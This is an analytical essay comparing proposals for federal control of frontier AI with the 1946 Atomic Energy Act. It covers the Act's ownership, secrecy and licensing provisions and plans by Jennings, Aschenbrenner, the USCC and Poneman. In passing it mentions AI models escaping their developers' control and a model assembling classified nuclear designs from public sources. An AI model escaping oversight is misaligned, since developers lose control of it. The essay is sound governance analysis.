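# Proposals to Govern Frontier AI on the Model of the Atomic Energy Act

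## What the 1946 Act did, and how to tell whether a proposal copies it

With the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, also called the McMahon Act, the U.S. Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly. Since 2023, commentators, legal scholars and legislators have proposed similar arrangements for frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Many make the atomic comparison without copying the statute. The strategist Charles Jennings came fairly close in a 2023 essay. According to *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he wanted the country "to nationalize key parts of AI" under a body modelled loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that held the atomic monopoly. Others draw on different parts of nuclear history. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*,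 recommends the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories and its long experience in keeping secrets. An essay in The National Interest (2025) takes its lessons from the 1954 revision of the Act, which let private firms into the field. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that Chris Lehane, a vice president of the AI company OpenAI, has invoked the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957 and does not derive from the 1946 Act.

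### From the Manhattan Project to the McMahon Act

During the Second World War, the US Army built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Engineer District, better known as the Manhattan Project. The War Department drafted the first bill to govern atomic energy after the war, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which left room for continued military control. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb wanted civilian control and feared the bill would restrict open research. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Representative May allowed only one day of public hearings. The physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to protest and won a second day, and President Truman eventually dropped the bill. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December 1945, and Truman signed the final version on August 1, 1946.

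In the months between, Congress made McMahon's draft stricter on secrecy and more lenient on ownership. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* records that Congress dropped a section allowing anyone to share basic scientific information freely. News of Soviet atomic spying had broken in early 1946. On ownership, *Antitrust Powers of the AEC* (Bechhoefer, 1970) cites the official history for a draft in which the commission would have owned all uranium and thorium once mined, and would have replaced the companies running its plants with its own employees within a year. The final text only licensed the trade in ore and let the companies keep running the plants.

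### The commission and its overseers

Section 2 put the programme under five commissioners. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent for staggered five-year terms and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could hold no other job. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, lists the first five: David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority; a businessman; a farmer who edited a newspaper; a banker who was also a reserve admiral; and a physicist.

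The armed forces kept a formal role in the commission's work. A military officer had to head its Division of Military Application, and a Military Liaison Committee from the War and Navy Departments had a right to information on anything it considered military. If the committee objected to a decision, it could go to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and either of them could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. The president also had to approve bomb production at least once a year, set the yearly output of bomb material, and could order the commission to hand weapons over to the forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that this last power covered custody of the weapons, not their use. Under Truman, the commission held almost the entire stockpile.

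Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house and no more than five of each nine from the same party. All bills mainly about atomic energy went to this committee. It could subpoena witnesses, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". A separate committee of nine civilians advised on scientific questions.

Although the commission was under civilian control, Buck reports that military programmes took most of its time and money for two decades, and that 1966 was the first year its budget was split about equally between weapons and peaceful uses.

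### What the state owned

Sections 4 and 5 established the core of the monopoly. Section 5 gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material, "now or hereafter produced", within US jurisdiction. The term covered plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotope 235. The commission could add any other material it found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction, so it could enlarge its monopoly without going back to Congress. It could lend the material out for research, medical treatment or licensed uses, in amounts too small for a bomb, but no private person could own it.

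Section 4 did the same for the plants, making the commission the "exclusive owner" of all facilities for producing fissionable material. Anyone else who owned one or produced the material faced up to five years in prison. The only facilities that could stay in private hands were research facilities that, in the commission's opinion, could not produce enough material for a weapon within a reasonable time.

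The law was looser outside this core. Private owners could hold uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell or export it once it was mined, and the commission could requisition supplies. Research needed no licence, and section 3 directed the commission to help pay for it.

American officials did consider licensing plants instead of owning them. In the same months they were drafting a plan for international control, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, and someone proposed licences with safeguards for reactors able to make weapons material. Bechhoefer writes that the planners emphatically rejected the idea. He quotes a State Department memorandum in which officials argued that if one authority is the only lawful manufacturer, any other plant is a grave violation in itself, whatever its operator says it is for. An inspector then has to establish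 only that the plant exists, which is much easier than working out what a licensee is really doing.

The argument persuaded a Senate committee with a conservative majority. James Newman, McMahon's adviser, later called it a paradox that conservative men in search of security had turned to "the radical expedient of state socialism". But the National Association of Manufacturers objected, and its spokesman wanted the commission to have only the authority that public safety and health required.

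### Licences for use

Section 7 required anyone who made, exported or operated a device that used fissionable material or atomic energy to have a licence from the commission, with exceptions for research and medical treatment. Whenever the commission judged that an industrial use had become practical, it had to write a report on the facts and on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president sent the report to Congress. The commission could issue a licence for that use only after a further ninety days with Congress in session, so that legislators had time to pass a law first.

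Bechhoefer, again following the official history, traces this procedure to a worry that somebody might invent a pill that could heat a house for a year when dropped into a pail of water, and that a single company might own it. The same worry led to the rules that licences be non-exclusive and revocable at any time, and that the commission refuse any licence likely to foster a monopoly.

Section 7 allowed licences for few activities. It ruled out a licence for any activity that produced fissionable material along the way, and power reactors produce plutonium. Private firms therefore could not use them to generate electricity, the use that later drew industry in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors today, states in a history that the 1946 law did not allow private commercial use. That slightly overstates the restriction in section 7 but is close to how it worked in practice,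 since Bechhoefer too finds the area open to private firms "extremely narrow".

### Secrecy from the moment of creation

Section 10 created a legal category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except data the commission decided it could publish without harming the common defence.

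Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data needs no such decision. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system, information that fits the definition is "born classified", even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government. Lawyers also call this the born secret doctrine, though neither phrase appears in the statute. In principle, a private physicist could make a discovery and lack the clearance to possess it. How far courts would enforce this is uncertain, because the government has sued an unwilling private party over restricted data only once, in 1979, and it dropped the case.

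The penalties for disclosing restricted data were severe but depended on the person's state of mind. Someone who intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the intent was to injure the United States and the jury recommended it, the sentence could be death or life imprisonment. Someone who lacked that intent but had reason to believe the data would have either effect faced up to ten years. Section 10 set no criminal penalty for disclosure without such intent or reason to believe. Under section 16, the commission could ask a court for an order against anyone about to violate the Act.

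The Act also barred contractors and licensees from giving an employee restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated the employee's "character, associations, and loyalty". The commission could not exchange information with other countries, including allies, about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

### Patents and payment

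A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention, which conflicts with both secrecy and government monopoly. Section 11 therefore abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for compensation. Anyone who made an invention useful for those purposes had to either describe it to the commission or apply for a patent, generally within sixty days. Inventors kept their patents for peaceful uses, but the commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest", after which the commission and its licensees could use the invention for a reasonable royalty. A Patent Compensation Board heard claims, and inventors who thought their royalty or award was too low could appeal to a federal court.

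The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and section 13 set out how. The commission named a price. An owner who thought it too low received half of that sum and could sue for the rest. The commission could have the property while a court was still deciding its value, so the owner had to wait for any further payment.

Few owners can have been in that position, because the Army had built the wartime plants and laboratories, and the government already owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country. Section 9 had the president transfer all of this from other agencies to the commission, which took over on January 1, 1947. The 1946 Act mainly stopped a private industry from starting, and it did rather little nationalizing, if that means moving a private company or its assets into state ownership.

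### State plants, private operators

Private companies nonetheless operated facilities within the monopoly from its first day. Under a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the state owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a company or university supplies the managers and staff. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, when the government asked the University of California to run what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. Buck notes that the government had used such contracts only in national emergencies until the commission continued them in peacetime.

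According to the Department of Energy Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the department sets research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. Sixteen of the department's seventeen national laboratories work this way. The 1946 Act had already required production contractors to submit to frequent inspection and get permission before subcontracting. The contractor can also change while the laboratory remains. Sandia's operator was a subsidiary of the manufacturer Western Electric, then of the defence company Lockheed Martin from 1993, and has been a subsidiary of Honeywell since 2017. Sandia credits the arrangement with shielding scientists from political pressure, but it is not a neutral judge because it operates under such a contract.

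Contractor operation is attractive for AI because the state can own a laboratory without staffing it with civil servants. A critic writing for OODA Loop rejects one such proposal, which would put AI infrastructure in federal hands and leave private companies to run it. The critic regards the AEC as a cautionary tale and wants open experimentation under light rules. Contractor operation answers only part of that complaint. It brings in private skill, but in 1947 the operator of a state plant could not sell the output or decide how much to make, and had no reason to look for customers.

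### The 1954 Act and the end of the AEC

The monopoly in its first form lasted eight years. Congress had half expected this, warning in section 1 that with so many unknowns any legislation would need revision. In a speech published by the Department of Justice (1957), Attorney General Herbert Brownell explained that the 1946 Act dated from a time when fear of the bomb overshadowed any commercial promise, and that experience had since shown industrial uses to be practical. The 1954 Act let private firms build and own reactors under federal licence and gave them better access to technical data. They still had to lease the fuel, and Buck dates the end of compulsory state ownership of it to a 1964 law. Secrecy changed less. Restricted data remained secret from creation, although the commission could now release whatever posed no "undue risk", an easier test than the old one. The commission also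 had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, tasks that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* concedes were difficult to combine. Criticism of its regulation grew, and in 1974 Congress abolished it. Its work passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration, now part of the Energy Department, and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licensing record people now cite in arguments about AI.

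### Five questions for an AI proposal

A proposal copies the 1946 Act to the extent that it matches the Act on five points: who owns the technology, who may build or run it, what is secret, who decides, and what the current owners are paid.

Applying them to AI requires finding equivalents for the nuclear terms. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a working model and can be copied as a file. A law also needs a line between dangerous and ordinary work. In 1946 Congress drew that line by capacity, exempting research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, legislators often draw it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

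| Question | Answer in the 1946 Act | What a faithful AI copy would do |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology? | The commission owns all fissionable material and every plant that could supply a bomb | Give a federal agency title to the weights of models above a threshold, and to the data centres that train them |
| Who may build or run it? | Contractors run state plants; licensees may pursue minor uses after a report to Congress; small-scale research is free | Ban private training above the threshold, hire firms to run state facilities, and license particular uses |
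| What is secret? | All data on weapons, material and power, from creation, unless the commission releases it | Treat a defined body of AI knowledge as secret from creation, including work done privately |
| Who decides? | Five civilian commissioners, with the president over weapons and a joint committee of Congress watching | Set up a civilian commission with its own line to the president and its own committee in Congress |
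| What are the present owners paid? | Just compensation; an owner who disputes the price gets half at once and may sue for the rest | Pay the companies for weights, data centres and patents, with courts settling disputes |

Ownership is the most useful test of whether a proposal follows the 1946 Act or the 1954 Act. Both Acts had a commission, a licensing system and secrecy from creation, so a proposal can contain all three and still follow the later law. A bill that requires AI companies to obtain a federal licence but lets them keep their models and data centres follows the 1954 Act, whatever its sponsors call it. Soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over companies that remain privately owned, is even further from the 1946 Act on ownership, though it may be close to it on who makes the decisions.

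The 1946 Act is least helpful on the question of compensation. Congress could address it briefly because the government was mostly transferring property to itself. Frontier AI's weights and data centres belong to companies and their investors, so a government that took them would have to pay for an existing industry.

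## The first calls for federal control, 2023 and 2024

Most of the people who called for federal control of AI companies in 2023 did not propose taking the companies' property, even though the companies were worth far less then than they are now. The journalist Dylan Matthews surveyed the ideas under discussion in an article that Low (2023) reposted as *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, wanted a regulator to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed chips that would save snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors could later check what a company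 had been doing.

Samuel Hammond, of the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, borrowed more from nuclear history. Matthews reports that Hammond wanted a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" inside the Energy Department, where officials and companies would coordinate safety measures. The project would also build computing centres with no internet connection, so that a powerful model could not escape online. Even this plan would have added public facilities alongside the private ones and let the companies keep their models.

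### Jennings's Humane AI Commission

Charles Jennings proposed nationalizing AI in a Politico essay in August 2023. According to *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he wanted a body called the "Humane AI Commission". Jennings argued that AI is as radically new as nuclear energy and the atomic bomb once were, and that the commercial incentives of a few companies are a poor way to govern it.

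In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their strongest models for six months. James Erwin's reply to advocates of nationalization, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (The Hill, 2023), describes the AEC model as an alternative to such a pause. Under that model, development would continue in facilities owned by the federal government and run by private companies, as the AEC's plants had been.

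Jennings's plan clearly assigns decisions to a federal commission, but its ownership principle covers "key parts of AI" without defining them. The phrase could mean the weights of the strongest models, the data centres, the chips or all of them, and it could cover three companies or thirty. The 1946 Act named the materials it covered, down to the isotope, and exempted research facilities too small to supply a bomb. Neither *What AI nationalization could really look like* nor Erwin reports a comparable threshold in Jennings's plan, and neither mentions a secrecy rule, a statute or a price.

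The plan would need a statute. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president might set up an advisory commission alone, but not one that took ownership of a company's models. The price has also become a bigger obstacle since 2023. *What AI nationalization could really look like* reported in 2026 that Hammond finds outright purchase implausible, partly because the leading companies now cost so much and partly because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control.

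Jennings returned to the subject that year, after the AI company Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He now wants government experts to test and approve the most advanced systems before release, and he uses the FDA as his example instead of the AEC. "The pharmaceutical companies own the IP, they do the innovation," he said, but they must convince the experts that a product is safe. AI companies would likewise keep ownership of their models and sell them.

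This proposal differs from the one of 2023, although the alarm behind it is the same. Like the 1954 Act, it allows private ownership under federal permission, but it is looser in one respect, because a reactor owner needed a permit before construction and Jennings's review would begin with a finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a thief could steal a model's weights, or a model could escape its developers' control, while the company was still training it or using it only in-house. A review before release would come too late to prevent either.

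### Did the AEC hold back nuclear power?

Erwin works for Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes. OODA Loop also carried his case for "unfettered experimentation." In his account, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put weapons ahead of electricity that could eventually have cost consumers almost nothing. By the 1970s, he says, the AEC's environmental record had discredited nuclear energy, and Congress abolished the agency. He says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then corrected the AEC's mistakes for fifteen years and allowed most of today's plants, until the public backlash against the AEC hurt the industry.

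Nuclear weapons came first, and the 1946 Act kept private firms out of nuclear electricity. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists one order for a power reactor in 1953, none in 1954, and no working unit in either year. That order was for Shippingport in Pennsylvania, where the Atomic Energy Commission owned the reactor and a local utility ran it.

It is harder to say how much electricity the country lost because of the monopoly. Once the 1954 Act let private firms build reactors, they did so slowly. EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011* counts 21 construction permits in the eleven years from 1955 to 1965, and only 13 working units at the end of 1964. Nuclear plants supplied 0.3 per cent of American electricity in 1965 and 1.4 per cent in 1970, according to its output figures. If the law had been the main obstacle, one would expect construction to have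 risen quickly after Congress changed it. The slow start suggests that immature engineering and high costs mattered at least as much. The commission was also paying to develop reactors during the monopoly years. The ban on private reactors may well have delayed the industry by some years, but it cannot explain why electricity never became almost free, because the private utilities that later owned the plants did not achieve that either.

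Erwin's account credits the wrong agency for the boom. Capacity had already risen from 7.0 million kilowatts in 1970 to 31.9 million in 1974, the AEC's last year, when nuclear plants supplied 6.1 per cent of the country's electricity. The number of working reactors peaked later, at 112 in 1990, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. EIA's *U.S. commercial nuclear capacity comes from reactors* (2011) traces most of the capacity still in use to reactors built between 1970 and 1990, a period that includes both agencies.

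Orders are better evidence than opening dates, because a reactor takes many years to build. Utilities had ordered 259 units by 2003, and EIA counts 124 of those, nearly half, as cancelled. The cancellations included every reactor ordered after 1973. The plants that opened in the late 1970s and the 1980s had therefore been ordered while the AEC was still in charge. The new regulator oversaw the completion of many of them, but new orders had nearly stopped within a few years of its creation. Slower growth in electricity demand, rising construction costs and tighter safety rules all contributed to the decline.

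The boom came after Congress had given up the monopoly and companies could own reactors under federal licence, so none of this makes the AEC a good model for what Jennings wanted in 2023. The boom is evidence for the 1954 Act over the 1946 Act, but it is poor evidence for unfettered experimentation, since every company needed a federal permit before it could build a reactor.

Erwin also criticises the commission for its weapons tests. He writes that it exploded bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and that hydrogen bomb tests at Bikini Atoll made nearby islands uninhabitable. These harms came from the weapons programme, and the armed forces would presumably have tested bombs too if Congress had left them in charge. The tests are still relevant to AI because the commission ran them, judged their safety and controlled much of the information about them. A federal body that both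 trained the strongest models and assessed them would be in a similar position.

Erwin's other examples have less to do with monopoly. The Defense Department began work on the computer network ARPANET in 1966 and restricted who could join. Erwin dates the internet to January 1, 1983, when a common language linked the separate networks, and concludes that government control delayed it by as much as 17 years. But his figure counts the time the department spent developing the technology as delay, and the common language came from Defense Department research. In aviation, Samuel Langley spent federal money, $1.6 million in today's dollars by Erwin's figure, on a flying machine that fell into the Potomac. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew, having spent about $70,000. The comparison is a fair warning about government projects, but it doesn't show the effects of a monopoly, because no law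 barred the Wrights from trying to fly.

Free-market critics have since also raised the problem of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2026, cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the board that set airline routes and prices. Kahn found capture so entrenched that he thought only abolishing the board would help consumers. The airlines were private companies under a regulator, so the example is a stronger argument against Jennings's later plan than against his earlier one.

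### A crash programme and a monopoly

The best-known proposals of 2024 took the Manhattan Project, not the AEC, as their model. The two did different jobs, though people often confuse them because the AEC inherited the project's plants. The Manhattan Project was a wartime Army programme to build a particular weapon before Germany could. It relied on emergency powers and military appropriations, and most members of Congress did not know what the money was for. Its managers needed to assemble people, materials and factories quickly. They had little need for a law on who else could build a bomb, because no American company was trying to.

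The 1946 Act set rules for everyone, in peacetime and with no end date. It covered fissionable material no matter who produced it, made private production a crime, and provided for oversight by Congress and payment to former owners. A wartime programme that is meant to close when its work is finished can do without most of these provisions.

For AI, the difference between a government project and a ban on private development matters in practice. A government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its own project without restricting private laboratories, or forbid private companies to train the strongest models without training any itself. The project would need only money and contracts, while the ban would need a statute that defines what it covers. In the 1940s the programme came first, so the government already owned nearly everything that the Act then reserved to it. A government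 that started an AI project today would be doing so after a private industry had formed.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. Its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the United States will have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after.

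He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He expects officials to act once there is evidence that models can help novices make biological weapons or can hack critical systems unaided, or once officials discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the laboratories. But he also argues that they would be right to act. He thinks a private company cannot protect its weights from the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. He expects the technology to become the most powerful military technology in existence, and thinks no chief executive should have sole command of it. He also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the facts changed every week and officials had to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run while a rival caught up.

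Hastings-Woodhouse's argument about spies supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping theft by well-resourced states may be impossible without government assistance. That assistance could mean guards, vetting and intelligence, which a company can receive while staying private. The Army also ran security for the Manhattan Project, and Soviet spies still stole secrets from it.

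Aschenbrenner's argument about command is harder to answer, because it concerns who should hold the power rather than how well anyone can guard it. He points out that Americans rely on courts, elections, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain their government's nuclear arsenal, rather than letting companies keep arsenals of their own. He would trust these checks over the special governance structures of AI companies, which he says collapsed at their first test. The obvious worry is that a single merged project would give one administration the concentrated power that he fears in a chief executive. He accepts that the checks on such a project still need designing, and complains that hardly anyone has worked on them.

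He leaves the legal form open and thinks it need not be literal nationalization. The laboratories might have the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or they might join a venture with the government and the big cloud computing companies. He writes that the laboratories would merge "voluntarily", and the quotation marks are his. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, companies could pursue civilian uses as private businesses, while military uses stayed with the government. In a footnote, he concedes that this is far from nuclear practice, where private firms make components but may never possess an assembled weapon. He calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

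In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach nonetheless describes it as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. That overstates the change in ownership, since the companies could survive as contractors or partners, but it is more accurate about who would make the decisions. A laboratory would keep its shareholders but lose most of its independence if it merged with its rivals on government terms and its leading researchers worked at a guarded site under official supervision.

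The deadline has not yet passed. By December 2026 some of the expected warning signs had appeared, including Mythos, but no merged project existed. The government had used narrower measures. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the export of two Anthropic models, then lifted the restriction. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes this as strong-arming the company into changing its safety protocols. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the wider arrangement a de facto licensing system, which the administration runs under an unpublished framework. Other writers think this kind of soft nationalization is more likely than a new Manhattan Project.

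### The Review Commission's race

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission can only advise. In November 2024, its twelve members voted unanimously for the *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the report defines as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

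The commissioners attached two measures. The first was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the funding for them. Congress usually approves funds one year at a time, so an agency needs special permission to promise payments far into the future, and companies don't build large data centres on a one-year commitment. The second was a "DX rating" for items the AI industry needs. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to serve national defence needs, the government can put a priority rating on an order, and the supplier must fill it before unrated ones. DX is the higher of the two ratings, so a chip maker would have to fill the programme's orders before those of its commercial customers and most other defence orders.

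The recommendation has little in common with the 1946 Act apart from its name. Nobody would lose a model or need a licence to train one. The companies would gain customers and a guaranteed place in the queue for chips. Their obligations in return are unclear, because the recommendation does not say who would own or could use an AGI that a company had built with public money. A contract could settle that, but Congress would presumably want a say in such an important issue.

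The recommendation also names no agency to run the programme, although it makes the secretary of defense responsible for assigning the rating. The Review Commission was much more specific about institutions the following year. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) recommends that Congress consider a single agency for export controls and sanctions, and lists the offices in the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments that should move into it. The 2024 recommendation specifies two procurement measures for the AGI programme and leaves Congress to work out the rest.

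The members want a race, and that purpose would also make the programme harder to abandon than the original. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a centralized project is wise, argues that its leaders should be free to abandon the race if they find that they cannot build AGI safely. That decision would be hard to make in a programme whose stated mission is to build AGI first, and companies with long contracts would have strong reasons to oppose it.

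### Poneman's laboratories

Daniel Poneman, deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, opens his 2024 paper by rejecting a simple comparison between AI and atomic energy. He writes that governments can no longer monopolize AI because private companies hold the talent and the intellectual property and are making the investments. He cites an estimate that AI is a $14 quadrillion business opportunity, more than a hundred times the world's annual economic output. He concedes that this may be wildly overstated, but his argument does not depend on the figure.

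Poneman wants to reuse the institutions that the Manhattan Project left behind. The Energy Department has some 14,000 federal officials who supervise, "at least theoretically", as he puts it, more than 95,000 contractors. Its laboratories house three of the world's fastest supercomputers. In the summer of 2024 the department launched an initiative called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), and Poneman would make it the centre of federal work on AI, including safety.

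He bases his approach to the companies on Idaho National Laboratory, whose scientists help several fiercely competitive firms develop new reactor designs at the same time. The laboratory keeps its teams apart and signs strict confidentiality agreements, so each firm can use public expertise without giving its secrets to a rival. An AI company could bring a model to a national laboratory for analysis on the same terms, retain ownership throughout, and take the model back afterward.

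The paper contains evidence that the department would struggle to keep up with industry. It has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now release new AI chips every year. Poneman concludes that the laboratories must adopt private technology faster. The gap also suggests that they would be better at partnering with AI developers and examining frontier models than at building the models themselves. The department has more to offer on electricity, which it knows well and which data centres need in enormous amounts. Poneman recommends deploying advanced reactors faster. Until 2023 he ran Centrus Energy, a company that enriches uranium for reactor fuel.

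Poneman also wants a comprehensive law on the deployment, use and export of AI, and names the 1954 Act as the example. He thinks such a law should come early, because the internet developed without one and engineers have been trying to add security to its open design ever since. Stable rules would also let companies invest with some confidence in what the government will allow. This is the part of the paper that would bind even companies that did not want to work with a laboratory, and it is the least developed. He does not say which models the law should cover or who should enforce it.

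### What Congress would have to pass

The three plans differ, but all would need action by Congress, and none includes the central provision of the 1946 Act, a ban on private ownership.

| Proposal | Who would own the models | Private work outside the project | What Congress would have to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Left open; perhaps a joint venture or defence contractors | Leading laboratories merge into the project; civilian uses return to the market later | Trillions of dollars for chips and power; posts that need Senate confirmation |
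| USCC | Not stated | No new limits | Funding, multiyear contracting authority, and a direction to the secretary of defense to assign the DX rating |
| Poneman | The companies | Continues under general rules | Money for the laboratories; a comprehensive law like the 1954 Act |

Aschenbrenner's version would require the most action from Congress. He suggested Senate confirmation himself, because even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project. The merger he described might also need legislation, since antitrust law is meant to stop the largest firms in an industry from combining. If one laboratory refused to join, the government would have to let it keep working alone or find legal authority to stop it.

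The Defense Production Act might supply that power. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the president can use it to make companies accept contracts necessary for national defence, and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to it. A president who directed enough computing capacity to a government project could leave too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. The companies would still own their weights and buildings, but the project would in practice have a monopoly on training frontier models.

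Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but whether a president could do it without the approval of Congress or the courts is contested. Such a monopoly would also lack the overseers that Congress created in 1946. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress set up a board of technical experts with binding power over the project's main decisions, including whether to train a new model, which is an authority the AEC's scientific advisers never had.

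## Could AI research be made secret by law?

The plans of 2023 and 2024 mostly concerned who would build frontier AI. The idea of making the science itself secret reached a wide audience through the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, about private meetings he had held with the Biden administration that May. By his account, officials compared AI to nuclear physics and wanted the industry to consist of two or three big companies working closely with the government. In another interview, quoted by Mind Matters, he said he had objected that nobody could control open-source AI, which anyone can download, because it is only mathematics and code. He says the officials replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War", and told him the government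 would do the same for mathematics or AI if it had to.

The story depends on Andreessen's word. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the public does not know whom he met or how those officials remember the conversation, and the administration's public measures were milder. Andreessen also had an interest in the story, since his firm invests in start-ups and he was explaining why he had backed Donald Trump. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports that Altman, of OpenAI, who had also attended meetings with the administration, said he had never heard anything like it. But Altman can speak only for his own meetings, and in Andreessen's story companies like his were the favoured few. In March 2026 the White House AI adviser David Sacks called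 Andreessen's account "True", according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), but this adds little because Sacks had held no post under Biden.

If an official did make the comparison, it was historically imprecise. Section 10 of the 1946 Act covered a great deal of engineering, but Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that scientists had openly published the underlying physics for decades before the bomb. A law that classified the mathematics of AI would go further than the 1946 Act did.

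People now use "born secret" for two different ideas about AI. One is that a model might reveal nuclear weapons information, which atomic energy law already makes secret. The other is that AI research might itself become secret from the moment it is created, as the title of the essay *Why the next leaps towards AGI may be born secret* suggests. The government could act on nuclear information under existing law, but it would need a new statute to classify AI research, and that statute would have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Only one court has directly addressed born secrecy, and its decision bears on both ideas.

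### The Progressive case

In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked from public material. The government sued under the 1954 Act to stop publication. Its lawyers accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

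Judge Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication until a full trial. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let someone build one in a basement, because building one takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom to publish, but wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war, in which people would lose their lives and therefore their free speech as well.

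The injunction failed to keep the information secret, because a newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much of it. The government then dropped its case before an appeals court could rule, so nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would have agreed with Warren. His decision was preliminary and binds no other court, but it remains the best precedent the government has.

### Nuclear secrets in a model's output

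Restricted data is secret no matter who works it out or how. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that this rule covers a bomb design that a language model assembles from public sources, much as Morland did. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. By their account, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Zhang and Henderson expected the risk to grow as models approached the level of a physics undergraduate, which frontier models have since passed.

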